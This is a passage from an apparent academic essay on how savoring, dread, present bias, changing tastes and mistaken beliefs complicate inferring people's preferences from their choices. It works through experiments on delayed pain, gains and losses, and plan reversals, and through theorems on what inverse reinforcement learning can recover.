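Anticipation has the largest lead over random purchases, at 26 percentage points for singles and 23 for couples. The lead for memories is about 12 points for singles and 10 for couples. Cosaert and Potoms compare this with an earlier study of hyperbolic discounting, where the lead was about 7 points.

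However, these figures do not separate savoring from discounting. A household that felt no savoring but gave later consumption a steadily rising weight would also pass the anticipation test. A household that discounted the future in the ordinary way would pass the memory test, because that test also lets the weights fall steadily over time. Cosaert and Potoms acknowledge that people would also push consumption later if they felt a loss when consuming less than they used to, and that the model's predictions would be almost identical.

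The differences between goods are more informative. Among the households that pass the anticipation test, spending on restaurants rises most over the year. Spending on movies, recreation services and long-distance travel also rises, while spending on milk, tobacco, pasta and butter is flat or falling. This pattern fits savoring, but children's shoes, men's shoes and motor fuel rank directly or almost directly after restaurants, ahead of movies. Few people look forward to buying fuel for months, and three months is a long time to savor even a restaurant meal.

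The results also depend on assumptions about what households could foresee and how accurate the price data are. The lead for anticipation falls to about 15 points when Cosaert and Potoms allow for moderate financial surprises, and to 3 or 4 when they allow for larger ones. If they instead allow for errors in the price data, the model with neither anticipation nor memories does almost as well for singles.

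### Gains and losses

Comparing gains with losses provides a better test. Under a single D(T), anyone who would rather gain $100 now than in a year must also prefer losing $100 in a year to losing it now. In *Waiting is painful*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2022) had some of their 329 students choose when to gain money and others choose when to lose it. The sums ran from 10 to 10,000 yuan and the delays from three days to a year. Students choosing between gains took the immediate one on 95.1% of questions, but those choosing between losses put the loss off on only 59.0%.

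If both groups had followed the same discount functions, those two percentages should have been about equal. Softmax noise does not explain the gap, because it would produce the same percentage for gains and losses that matter equally, and fewer errors about losses if losses matter more.

Researchers could easily miss this pattern. Sun and colleagues point out that the usual questions offer a choice between a smaller loss now and a larger one later. A person who dreads the loss will take the smaller one now, but so will a person who discounts future losses only slightly. To tell them apart, the analyst has to offer an immediate loss that is at least as large as the later one.

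Hardisty and Weber (2020), in *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread*, offer an explanation based on three main studies and twelve supplementary ones. People enjoy imagining a good event to come but dislike waiting for it, so the two feelings largely cancel. They dislike both imagining a bad event and waiting for it.

Suppose imagining an event contributes 0.3 to α and the irritation of waiting contributes 0.2. For a gain, the irritation offsets some of the pleasure of imagining it, so the net α is 0.1, and with γ = δ = 0.9 a week's delay gives a weight of 0.99. For a loss, both feelings are unpleasant, so they add up to 0.5 and the weight is 1.35. A person with these feelings therefore prefers to have both gains and losses immediately. A learner trained only on her choices about gains would estimate that she discounts by 1% a week and has no anticipatory feelings, although she has strong ones.

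A skeptic can again respond by proposing separate discount functions for gains and losses. Hardisty (2011), in *Temporal Discounting of Losses*, found that people discount losses much less than gains in choices about money, the environment and health, so having two functions would at least be useful in many settings. But the skeptic could not explain why they differ.

Dread doesn't fully explain choices about losing money either. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues asked 259 students to pick any time in the next year to lose a sum of money. When the sum was 10 yuan, 45.9% chose to lose it immediately, but when it was 10,000 yuan, only 11.3% did. If dread grew in proportion to the loss, the two percentages would be the same, and if it grew faster than the loss, more people would choose to lose the larger sum immediately. Perhaps people pay a small debt right away so they don't have to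 remember it, but put off a large one because it is hard to pay today.

The preference for having bad things happen sooner is clearer for misfortunes other than losing money. Sun and colleagues asked 194 students whether they would rather have each of four misfortunes now or later: being stung by a hornet, looking foolish in front of classmates, being expelled from a club and doing badly in a competition. More than 60% chose now in each case, compared with about 55% for losing 100 yuan.

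Across five studies, *Feelings of dread and intertemporal choice* (Harris, 2012) found that most people put off losing money or property but were divided over pain, embarrassment and social rejection. Many wanted these experiences immediately, and others put them off as long as they could. People who hurried one tended to hurry the others, but their choices were unrelated to how impatient they were for rewards. If a single discount function governed both, the people most impatient for rewards should have been the keenest to postpone pain. Harris also asked people when they wanted to learn how painful a vaccination would be. According to Sun and colleagues, most chose to find out just before it, a preference that no discount function can explain.

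*Asymmetric anticipatory emotions and economic preferences* (2026) uses economic survey data to estimate how strongly individuals feel about future gains and losses. According to Scientific Frontline's *New research reveals how dread shapes decision-making* (2026), dread weighed more than six times as much as savoring, while losses that had already happened weighed only about twice as much as gains. PsyPost's *The psychology behind why we pay to avoid uncertainty* reports that people with strong dread were less willing to take risks and less willing to wait for rewards. The researchers suggest that waiting for an uncertain reward prolongs the worry that it will not come, so an anxious person takes what they can get now. A preference learner would infer from this choice that the person is impatient.

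Harris found that dread and impatience are unrelated, which seems to conflict with this link, but the two studies measured different things. Harris looked at when people wanted particular bad experiences to happen, while the 2026 study estimated a general tendency to feel bad about possible losses. The evidence for the link is only a correlation between people, and the researchers call it "suggestive" in their abstract.

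### Waiting for pain

Pain is useful to experimenters because people cannot save, borrow or trade it, and experimenters can deliver it on schedule. In *Neurobiological substrates of dread* (2006), Berns and colleagues scanned people's brains while they waited for electric shocks. Some participants dreaded the wait so much that they chose a stronger shock to avoid it. Even on trials without a choice, the researchers could tell these people apart from milder dreaders by how fast activity in parts of the brain's pain network rose during the wait.

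The choices rule out any discount function that gives later pain less weight, though a rising D(T) would fit them. The scans are harder for the skeptic to dismiss, because they suggest that something unpleasant happens during the wait itself, which a weight on future outcomes gives no reason to expect. But the scans are not choice data, so most preference learners would not receive them as input.

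Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) studied how dread grows with delay in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*. Thirty-five people repeatedly chose between two series of shocks to the hand that differed in number and timing, with delays of up to about 15 minutes, and received the shocks they chose. They picked the larger number of shocks about a third of the time, usually to get them sooner. Eight always chose the earlier shocks, however many there were.

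The researchers left those eight out of their detailed analysis, along with two who did not mind the shocks. Of the other 25, 12 preferred earlier pain, 4 preferred later pain and 7 chose fewer shocks regardless of timing. The last two preferred earlier pain over short delays but later pain over long ones, as D(T) = γ^T(1 + αT) predicts.

In a second experiment, Story and colleagues asked 30 people about imaginary dental appointments between today and 237 days away. They told participants that the date would not affect their dental health, because people might otherwise choose an early appointment to keep a tooth from getting worse. Half of the participants preferred earlier pain, and only three preferred later pain.

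In the model that best fitted the group as a whole in both experiments, dread grows as the pain approaches and is not itself discounted. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.3, D(T) in this model rises from 1 toward 2.7 and levels off, whereas in the earlier formula it peaks at 1.49 and then falls. The earlier formula came second for the shocks and third for the dentist. Exponential discounting fitted barely better than a model that ignored delay for the dentist, and worse than that model for the shocks.

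A skeptic would say that these are just different shapes of D(T). In the experiments, the weight on pain rises quickly at first and then more slowly, and a discount function with the same shape would fit equally well. The comparison included only one pure discounting model, which predicts a preference for later pain, so its failure is not evidence against other discount functions.

One result is harder to explain this way. Story and colleagues described the outcomes as increases from a low baseline in half of the shock trials and as reductions from a high maximum in the other half, but the shocks on offer were the same. People chose earlier pain 73.7% of the time when the outcomes were described as increases and 67.3% when they were described as reductions. The description might well change how people feel about the shocks, but it should not change their attitude to time. However, the difference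 is small, and descriptions influence many choices that have nothing to do with dread.

*Social discounting of pain* reports that its own model cannot easily separate dread from discounting in any one person. It suggests asking about past pain as well as future pain, because people can discount past events but can't dread them. This way of isolating dread does not depend on descriptions.

*The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting* makes this kind of comparison for good and bad events in general, in six studies with 1,077 participants. People discounted gains more than losses, and the difference was larger for future events than for past ones. The difference was also related to the emotions people reported while anticipating or remembering the events. The researchers ruled out loss aversion and uncertainty as explanations. If the difference came only from how people weigh distance in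 time, it should have been about as large for past events as for future ones. Explaining the results by discounting alone would require four separate functions, for future gains, future losses, past gains and past losses.

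## The view that the behavior is time inconsistency

A discount function that imitates savoring is not exponential, so anyone who follows it will sometimes change their mind about when things should happen. Economists already explain such changes without feelings about the future, by assuming that people give extra weight to whatever is happening now and so make sensible plans and then abandon them.

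### Present bias

The usual formula is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) write as the weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. The δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β multiplies the weight on every future period. A person with β below 1 is present-biased. Because β cancels out in choices between two future dates, the same person can be patient about next year and impatient about today.

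Time inconsistency could explain why a man has meant to take his Huntington's test every spring for ten years but hasn't. Suppose the time and trouble of the consultations have a value of −1 to him, the result is worth 1.5 a year later, β = 0.6 and δ = 1. Going this spring is worth −1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = −0.1, so he stays at home. Going next spring is worth 0.6 × (−1 + 1.5) = 0.3, so he plans to go then, but a year later he makes the same calculation and puts it off again. A learner that assumes consistent plans would infer that the test isn't worth the trouble to him. Yet if he had paid a deposit of 0.5 that he could get back only by turning up this spring, going now would be worth 0.4 to him, and he would go.

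Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, show that hyperbolic discounters may keep putting something off even when it requires no effort or expense. In their model, people can take one period to learn how much self-control they will have. Those with consistent preferences do this whenever it would benefit them, but hyperbolic discounters may keep delaying it.

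### Refusing news to keep a later self in line

A present-biased person may also refuse free information. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) model someone who can consume a good that may harm their future welfare. The person can learn for free how harmful it is, but can't commit to what they will consume or learn later. Carrillo and Mariotti show that such a person may stop learning before they know how harmful the good is, because ignorance keeps their later selves careful.

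Suppose the man at risk of Huntington's disease is saving in case he needs care. Next year he could spend the money instead, for a pleasure of 4. The year after that, he would miss the money, a loss of 6 if he is healthy and 14 if he carries the gene. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, next year's self will spend the money if he expects the later loss to be less than 8.

Without the test he expects a cost of 10, so he saves. After a bad result he expects 14 and still saves. But after a good result he expects only 6, and he spends. Today, the man sees both the pleasure and the cost as in the future, so he considers spending a mistake, with a loss of 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1. He has a 50% chance of a good result, so the expected loss from taking the test is 0.5. If the test has no other use, he refuses it.

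Next year's self would want a result before deciding, so this works only if that self can't get one. Carrillo and Mariotti's model doesn't need that restriction. In it, each self can keep learning for free, but its successors also learn whatever it learns. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every self is better off when learning stops early than when all of them learn everything.

So a man with correct beliefs and no dread can refuse a free test. In this example, he fears what he would do after good news, whereas a man with dread fears bad news. If the first man locked his savings in a fund he couldn't touch, the test could no longer hurt him, and any small practical benefit would persuade him to take it. Locking up savings would not remove dread. Kőszegi (2010) makes the same distinction in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*: present-biased people avoid information to influence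 their later choices, while people with anticipatory feelings may avoid it even when they have no choices left to make.

Ignorance can also weaken self-control. In an experiment with restaurant-style meals, *Strategic self-ignorance* found that 58% of people ignored free calorie information, and that those at risk ate significantly more as a result. The paper attributes this to both present bias and guilt, since people feel less guilty about enjoying a meal when they don't know how fattening it is. Because this guilt is a feeling that depends on a belief, present bias is only part of the explanation.

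### How anticipation changes plans

The woman who savors her dinners has D(T) = 0.9^T(1 + 0.3T). If T is counted in days, this function is highest at six days, so she books a dinner worth 10 for day 6, which makes it worth 14.9 to her today. By day 6, she has already had the pleasure of looking forward to it. Eating that night is worth 10, and eating six days later is worth 14.9, so she wants to move the booking. If she can always move it and never foresees that she will, she never eats the dinner.

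Her plans for unpleasant events change too. A dental visit 30 days away has a weight of 0.42, so she would rather wait than go today. With 17 days left, the weight is 1.02, and she would rather go at once.

Loewenstein, and later Caplin and Leahy, attributed such changes of plan to feelings that pass. In Caplin and Leahy's two-period model, for example, an investor might choose between a safe fund worth 10 and a risky one worth 11 that causes anxiety worth 2 during the wait. Before the wait, she prefers the safe fund, by 10 to 9. Once the wait is over, the anxiety is in the past and she prefers the risky fund, by 11 to 10. If she knows she will be free to switch, she will expect to end up with the risky fund and be anxious even if she first chooses the safe one.

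Kőszegi points out that in both of these earlier papers, the person has different utility functions at different times. He shows that plans can fail even if the person's utility function never changes. In his example, someone going to a restaurant cares about both what she expects to eat and what she actually eats.

| | Eats a light meal | Eats a rich meal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a light meal | 2 | 3 |
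| Expected a rich meal | 0 | 1 |

She agrees with every number in the table both before and during the meal. Among the plans in which she eats what she expects, the best is the light meal, which gives her 2. But by the time she orders, her expectations have already had their effect and she can't change them. If she has been expecting a light meal, the rich one gives her 3, so she orders it. She knows this about herself and can't expect a light meal, so she expects a rich one, eats it and gets 1.

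### Expectations that fulfill themselves

Kőszegi calls this outcome a personal equilibrium, in which at each point the person does what is best given their expectations, and their expectations match what they will do. In the restaurant, only choosing the rich meal meets both conditions.

Some situations have more than one personal equilibrium. Suppose a basketball player is recovering from knee surgery. If she expects to train, training gives her a utility of 3 and skipping it gives her 2. If she expects to skip it, she is too discouraged to get much from training, so training gives her 0 and skipping gives her 1. Either way, she does what she expected to do, so both plans are personal equilibria. She would be better off in the one where she trains, but preferring it isn't enough to get her there.

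A preference learner that observes a player skipping training will infer that she prefers to skip it. But another player with the same preferences may train every day, so complete information about what each player wants might not be enough to predict which of them will train.

Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin suggested elsewhere that people choose the best plan they can be sure of carrying out, which would remove most of this ambiguity. Kőszegi doubts that people can always do so, for instance when they are generally pessimistic about their lives.

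Expectations can also make an option affect behavior even when nobody chooses it. In another of Kőszegi's examples, the player can train hard, skip training or do a mediocre job. If she expects to train hard, she will settle for a mediocre job, and if she expects to do a mediocre job, she will skip. Only skipping is an equilibrium. In a second version, she can hire a motivating trainer instead of doing a mediocre job. If she expects to skip, she will want the trainer, and if she expects to use the trainer, she will want to train hard alone. Only training hard alone is an equilibrium, so the option of hiring a trainer changes what she does even though she doesn't hire one.

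No fixed ranking of training and skipping can explain both choices. Present bias can't explain them either, because the player makes only one decision. Options that a present-biased person doesn't choose can affect their behavior only through the strategies of their earlier and later selves.

Kőszegi proposes making choices rare to find out what the restaurant-goer wants once her expectations are in place. The analyst could give her a light meal 99% of the time and let her choose the other 1%. She will then expect a light meal, and if she orders the rich one when she can choose, the analyst learns that she values it more (3) than the light one (2) given that expectation. Her own choices can't reveal everything she felt beforehand about meals she did not expect, because her expectations are always correct. To learn about those feelings, Kőszegi suggests asking someone who knows her preferences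 to choose for her.

Kőszegi also proves that anticipation can show up in a person's choices in only three ways: self-fulfilling expectations, inconsistent plans and preferences about when to receive news. Given a mild technical assumption, anyone who shows none of these behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. A learner that attributes every change of plan to present bias therefore discards some of the limited evidence of anticipation in people's choices.

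### Which way plans change

Present bias and savoring usually push plans in opposite directions. Suppose a present-biased person with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 can have a treat worth 10 on day 30 or one worth 12 on day 31. A month ahead, the treats are worth 6 and 7.2 to them, so they plan to wait for the larger one. On day 30, the smaller treat is worth 10 and the larger one is still worth 7.2, so they take the smaller one.

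Suppose the woman who savors can have a dinner worth 10 on day 30 or one worth 9 on day 31. A month ahead, she values them at 4.2 and 3.5, so she chooses the earlier one. On day 30 she values them at 10 and 10.5, so she switches to the later one, even though that dinner is worse.

| | As a good event gets near | As a bad event gets near |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Brings it forward | Puts it off |
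| Savoring and dread with this D(T) | Puts it off | Brings it forward |

An analyst who sees someone repeatedly postpone pleasures and hurry through chores can therefore rule out present bias as the only cause. The opposite pattern is less informative. The restaurant-goer plans a light meal if she can, then orders a rich one when the time comes. She seems to be giving in to temptation, but she orders the rich meal because of her feelings about what she expected.

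Economists often look for present bias by asking whether people will pay to restrict their own later choices. To see why savoring can produce the same demand, suppose the woman's dinner voucher is valid until day 30. Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of dealing with inconsistent preferences, and each gives a different date:

- If she is resolute, she sticks to her first plan and eats on day 6.
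- If she is naive, she makes a new plan every day without realizing that she will change it, and eats on day 30, when the voucher is about to expire.
- If she is sophisticated, she predicts her later choices and eats on day 12. From day 13 on, she would always rather wait for the last day. On day 12 that is still 18 days away and worth only 9.6, so she prefers to eat.

On day 0, the sophisticated woman values a dinner on day 12 at 13.0 and one on day 6 at 14.9, so she would pay up to 1.9 for a day 6 booking that she couldn't move. A present-biased person might also pay for a fixed booking, but to stop themselves from eating too early. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs to know which change of date the person is trying to prevent.

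Even a wish for commitment may not show time inconsistency. The injured basketball player might pay to commit to training although she would willingly train if she expected to, because she needs the commitment only to change her expectations. For this reason, Kőszegi rejects the wish for commitment as a definition of time inconsistency. Epstein's lottery player also wanted a commitment, and turned down the option of swapping her ticket so that she could go on dreaming.

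People who don't want commitment may still be present-biased or love to savor, because naive people of either kind see no need for it. Cosaert and Potoms include an internal commitment mechanism in their model of savoring, which keeps people to their plans, so these people would savor without changing their minds or paying anyone to restrain them.

### Following people over several weeks

Most experiments on time inconsistency ask about every date in a single session, so they cannot show whether people carry out their plans. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice Reversal without Temptation*, required students at the University of Bologna to attend three sessions, two weeks apart. Each student had to listen to an annoying noise for 20 minutes in one of the sessions and ranked the dates by preference. Students received €30 whichever date they listened on. They all heard a three-minute sample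 first, so that curiosity would not be a reason to choose the earliest date.

Under any discount function that falls with delay, including hyperbolic ones, students should put the noise off for as long as possible and never change their minds. Only 6.8% of the 161 who completed the experiment ranked the dates from latest to earliest. About two thirds wanted to listen immediately, and 84% preferred listening in two weeks to listening in four. Dread would explain both preferences, though students may also have wanted to get a chore out of the way.

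Dread explains less about how the students changed their minds. Casari and Dragone compared three choices:

- A: at the first session, listen now or in two weeks.
- B: at the first session, listen in two weeks or in four.
- C: at the second session, listen now or in two weeks.

If only the length of the delay matters, A and C are the same choice, and the student should answer them the same way. This holds for present bias and for savoring and dread that work through D(T). Of the 90 students who had not heard the full noise at the first session, 46 changed their preference, and 35 of those answered A and C differently. Only the other 11 changed in a way that some discount function could produce.

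Casari and Dragone think the main cause was uncertainty about how unpleasant or inconvenient the noise would be on a particular day. In support of this, 44 of the 114 students with usable data wanted to buy the right to revise their ranking later. People who distrusted their later selves would have had reason to avoid having that right.

Zokaei Ashtiani (2017), in *Essay in Decision Making*, reports a similar experiment with a pleasant outcome, which he ran in Rome with Daniela Di Cagno and Francesco Farina. Over three sessions, also two weeks apart, 58 students ranked the dates on which they would like a cappuccino and a croissant. At the first session, about 47% of students wanted to wait for a later session, and 57% reversed their initial choices during the experiment. Students who chose to eat on the day of a session could postpone their breakfast until the next day, and the researchers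 took postponing as a sign of anticipatory feelings. Of the students who reversed, 58% postponed at least once.

Di Cagno, Farina and Ashtiani (2019), in *Anticipatory Feelings in Intertemporal Choice on Consumption*, conclude that anticipation is a significant possible explanation for the reversals, even after they control for risk aversion, uncertainty and time inconsistency. However, their measure of anticipation is a choice to wait, which can't show whether the student enjoyed waiting. A student might put off a croissant by a day because they aren't hungry or because tomorrow is more convenient. Hunger is a less likely explanation, because students who were given breakfast beforehand did not choose significantly differently.

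The students' rankings give some support to savoring. At the first session, 23% preferred the third date to the second, and when the second date arrived, 33% wanted to wait for the third. Present bias predicts that this share would fall. But the share who preferred waiting two weeks to eating that day fell from 45% at the first session to 33% at the second, which no fixed discount function can explain. With so few students, neither change is strong evidence, and Zokaei Ashtiani calls the experiment a pilot.

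Bigoni, Dragone and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Time Preferences for Leisure*, also followed people over time and found that most wanted money sooner but put off leisure. A learner that estimated their impatience from choices about money would therefore mispredict their choices about leisure.

### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Even a learner that correctly models someone as time inconsistent, using their exact discount function, may be unable to infer what that person wants. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, a hyperbolic discounter buys a membership and then goes home without exercising. The table gives Skalse and Abate's rewards for one such person and the rewards for a second person invented for comparison.

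| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one person wants to be fit but keeps failing to exercise, and another likes being a gym member but gets nothing from exercise. Both are naive and discount hyperbolically with k = 1. At the start, each values buying a membership 1 unit of utility more than going home. Once they have joined, each values going home 1 unit more than exercising. With softmax noise and α = 1, each buys the membership 73% of the time and, after joining, exercises 27% of the time, so even unlimited data on their choices at this gym would not tell them apart.

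The difference matters for an assistant meant to help them follow a consistent plan. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, exercise is worth −16 + 27 = 11 to the first person once they have joined, and −1 to the second. The assistant should encourage the first to exercise and leave the second alone.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment in which a sequence of choices must end after a limited number of steps. For any true reward function, there is another that produces exactly the same behavior under the person's discount function but leads to a different policy under a second one, as long as the two give different weights to the next period. The theorem applies to resolute, naive and sophisticated people with softmax noise. If someone discounts exponentially and the assistant uses the same rate, the remaining ambiguity does no harm, because every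 reward function that fits the behavior leads to the same actions.

The theorem applies to one environment at a time. An assistant that also saw the two gym members choose between money and better fitness could tell them apart, although other pairs of reward functions might still fit all their choices.

Skalse and Abate allow a discount function to take any shape, provided that it starts at 1 and never exceeds 1. This allows weak savoring. With γ = 0.9, the function D(T) = γ^T(1 + αT) never exceeds 1 if α is at most about 0.11. The woman's α is 0.3, so D(1) is 1.17 and the theorem does not apply to her.

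The same kind of ambiguity still arises in her case. Suppose she chooses to do a chore with an immediate value of −10.5 and a benefit of 10 the next day. Its total value to her is −10.5 + 1.17 × 10 = 1.2, the same as that of a pastime that gives her 1.2 immediately and nothing later. Even a learner given her exact discount function could not infer from this choice alone whether she enjoyed the activity or put up with it for the next day's benefit.

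## The view that the behavior is noise, changing tastes or mistaken belief

A skeptic may doubt that postponing a dinner or refusing a test reflects a settled attitude to the future. People press the wrong button, feel differently from one day to the next, and get the odds wrong. Most preference learners already allow for at least one of these, so they can fit the same choices without assuming savoring, dread or present bias.

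### Random error

Suppose a learner has ten years of data on the man at risk of Huntington's disease, who declined a free test worth 1.5 to him every spring. The learner assumes softmax noise and no anticipatory feelings, so it calculates his probability of declining as 1/(1 + e^(1.5α)). This is 18% at α = 1 and never more than 50%. Ten refusals in a row have a probability of about 4 in 100 million at α = 1, but 1 in 1,024 at α = 0. The learner therefore estimates that α = 0, which means that he chooses at random. It would infer the same about the woman if she postpones her dinners more often than not. An assistant that relied on this estimate would book the man's test for him and treat his refusals as random errors.

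If the learner fits one α to everything he does, the refusals also distort its predictions about his other choices. Suppose he also made 30 choices about work and money, in each of which one option was better by 1.5, and took the better option 27 times. From those choices alone, α is about 1.5. Adding the ten refusals reduces it to about 0.5. The learner then predicts that he will take the better option in such choices only two thirds of the time, though he actually does so 90% of the time. It also predicts a two-thirds chance that he will take the test next spring. Evans and colleagues found the same effect with their simulated walker. The learner that treated his café visit as noise could predict little about where he would eat next.

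Slips should turn up in all kinds of choices, so ten on the same subject are suspicious. A sharper check uses two options that the standard model values equally. In the coin flip for the French dinner, the woman can hear the result tonight or at the restaurant door. If she can't use the news, the model values both options the same, so softmax predicts that she will choose each half the time, whatever α is.

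Suppose 200 people each make this choice once and 70% want to hear tonight. If people chose at random, the standard error of that share would be √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points, so 70% is about 5.7 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. Random choice would produce a gap this large less than once in ten million experiments.

The calculation assumes 200 independent choices. If 20 people choose ten times each and never change their answer, there are only 20 independent observations, and 70% is 1.8 standard errors from chance. An even split doesn't prove randomness, since half the people may want early news and the other half late news. Repeated choices would distinguish these preferences from randomness, because someone who answers at random has only a 1 in 512 chance of giving the same answer ten times in a row.

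### Defaults and inattention

The chance test rules out pure noise, but not a habit of pressing the top button. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models the log odds of choosing the first of two options, log(p/(1 − p)), as η + βΔ, where p is the probability of choosing the first option. Δ is the difference in value that the person would see on reflection, β measures how much attention they pay to that difference, and η is a pull toward one option that is unrelated to its value. With Δ = 0 and η = 0.85, the person would choose the first option 70% of the time.

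The analyst can test whether position is responsible by swapping the labels, so that half of the people see "tonight" first and half see it second. If only position matters, 70% choose "tonight" when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, whereas if only the timing of the news matters, 70% choose it in both cases. If the shares are instead 80% and 58%, the log odds are 1.39 and 0.32. Their average, 0.85, is the effect of the option itself, and half the gap, 0.53, is the effect of its position.

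Swapping does not expose a habit tied to the option, such as opening every message as soon as it arrives. Xing shows that a fitted reward absorbs such defaults, and proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. The analyst should therefore also charge for the earlier news, because someone who opens messages out of habit has no reason to pay $2 to hear tonight. The price has to be large enough to notice, and the analyst should charge some people for the later news instead, to find those who would pay to wait.

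Inattention can also hide a preference. People may split evenly between two options because the options are close in value, or because the difference is large but hard to see. Someone who hears about a genetic test in a two-minute phone call may not picture the years of living with the result. Xing calculates that halving people's attention quadruples the number of choices an analyst needs to learn which option they prefer. Timing the answers may help, since in a set of perceptual comparisons that Xing analyzed, response times carried information that single choices lacked about the size of the difference.

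### Tastes that change from day to day

Changes in mood, unlike softmax noise, need not be symmetrical. A person may slightly prefer one thing on most days and strongly prefer another on a few. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that such a person can keep abandoning their plans without being time inconsistent.

In their example, someone chooses a snack a week ahead. On the day, there is an 80% chance that they will prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility, and a 20% chance that they will feel gorged and prefer the healthy one by 5. In advance, the healthy snack is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so they choose it. When the day comes, they switch to the unhealthy snack 80% of the time. Both decisions are the best they could make with what they knew, so they have not given in to temptation.

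Economists often cite an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998) as a clear case of present bias. About 50% of its participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did when the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky can reproduce these figures with consistent people. Suppose everyone has the tastes in the example, but 62% already know a week ahead how they will feel. The other 38% all choose the healthy snack in advance, and so do a fifth of those who know, for a total of about 50%. On the day, only 20% of the whole group want it, so about 30% switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way.

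Their main theorem generalizes the example to options that lie along a single dimension, such as how much of a job to do this week, when each person has a favorite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. It also covers any choice between two options. Suppose the analyst knows how a person ranks all the options in advance, and how often they have each possible ranking on the day. Consistent preferences can explain these data unless the person ranks some pair of options one way in advance and the opposite way every time on the day. If the person's ranking of a pair on the day matches their advance ranking even rarely, their preference on those occasions could be strong enough to justify the original plan, because the data show which option people prefer but not by how much.

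Few experiments find such complete reversals, so estimates of present bias depend on what the analyst assumes people learned after making their plans. In another example from Strack and Taubinsky, a person with logarithmic utility plans to split some money equally between two weeks. When the first week arrives, they spend 5/7 of the money half the time and 1/3 otherwise. If they have just learned how much they need this week, β is 2/3, which means strong present bias. If they have learned how much they will need next week, β is 1.2, a bias toward the future. If they have learned something about both, β can be exactly 1. In real data from an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger on when people do tedious work, any β between 0.66 and 1.12 fits, even after Strack and Taubinsky drop the most extreme 20% of the individual estimates.

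There is also direct evidence that moods and news matter. If stable present bias caused the revisions, the same people should revise the same way each time. Strack and Taubinsky cite a food-delivery experiment by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, in which the correlation between a person's revisions on two occasions was only 0.2 to 0.33. Stable differences between people therefore explain 4% to 11% of the variation. Changing tastes would also fit the changes of mind in Casari and Dragone's annoying-noise experiment.

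The theorem weakens the case for savoring as much as the case for present bias. Suppose the woman books dinner for day 6 and postpones it on 70% of such occasions. Perhaps she is usually a little tired and prefers waiting by 1 unit of utility, but sometimes longs to go out and prefers eating that night by 3. Eating on day 6 is then better on average by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 units, so booking it was sensible. The analyst could reject consistent preferences only if she postponed every time.

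### Pricing a change of plan

Willingness to pay can show whether a person is time inconsistent when rankings alone cannot. Strack and Taubinsky imagine that the person choosing a snack also states how much they would pay to get their preferred one instead of the other. A week ahead, they would pay $1 for the healthy snack. On the day, they would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time, so the healthy snack is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more on average. The two figures would be equal for a consistent person, so the drop from $1 to $0.20 measures inconsistency.

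This works under four conditions:

- The value of the money adds to the value of the snack and does not depend on which snack the person gets.
- The analyst knows how utility rises with money. For small sums it is reasonable to assume that it rises in proportion.
- The person's mood, and anything they learn between the two choices, leaves the value of money unchanged.
- The sums on offer are large enough to reveal the most the person would pay.

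The third condition is the hardest to meet. Strack and Taubinsky suggest scheduling the two choices close together and the payment much later, so that nothing the person learns between the choices affects what the money is worth to them. The version they published in 2026 keeps this method as the main way around their negative result.

The analyst could do the same with dinners. Suppose the woman would pay $2 today, out of next year's budget, to eat on day 6 rather than day 12. If on day 6 she would pay $5 on average to wait until day 12, changing tastes cannot explain the shift. Present bias cannot explain it either, because it would have moved the average toward eating at once.

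Changing tastes also don't explain why anyone refuses free information. People who are unsure what they will want have more reason than others to gather it and keep their options open.

### False beliefs

The consistent person in Strack and Taubinsky's model knows how often each mood will occur. Someone who doesn't know this may also abandon their plans, and the same theorem implies that an analyst who sees only the revisions can rarely detect the mistaken belief.

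A false belief can make the Huntington's test look pointless. The man expects to keep working if he learns nothing. A bad result would lead him to retire, which improves his life by 3 if he carries the gene. If he thinks his risk is q, the test is worth 3q to him, or 1.5 at 50% and 0.15 at 5%. If the tedium of the consultations subtracts 0.5, he goes at 50% and declines at 5%. But a false belief cannot push the test's value below zero, so it explains a refusal only when taking the test has some drawback.

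The analyst cannot infer his belief from his refusal, because a man who puts his risk at 5% and would gain 3 from retiring has as much reason to go as one who puts it at 50% and would gain 0.3. The analyst can ask him what he thinks his risk is, or tell him the true figure. If a false belief was keeping him away, learning the true figure should bring him in, but if he dreads a bad result, it may make him more eager to avoid the clinic.

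Evans and colleagues built a learner that infers a person's beliefs and preferences together. It describes each possible person by their utilities, their beliefs about the world, how they discount, whether they foresee their own inconsistency, and how noisy their choices are. It then finds the combinations that best fit what the person did.

In one case, a walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café, passing a noodle shop that is closed. He may have gone that way to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop, or because he wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop was closed. The walk suggests that he likes noodles a great deal if he thought the shop was open, but gives no evidence about his liking for noodles if he knew it was closed. The learner judged a false belief more likely than avoiding temptation, because avoiding temptation fits the route only for a narrow range of utilities.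 People who explained the walk in their own words also favored the false-belief explanation.

Of 50 human judges, 54% also thought that the walker who mostly ate doughnuts preferred the café, close to the learner's 0.59. This is weak evidence that the learner is accurate, because the walker was simulated and the learner was compared with the judges' opinions. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard.

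### Optimism that people choose

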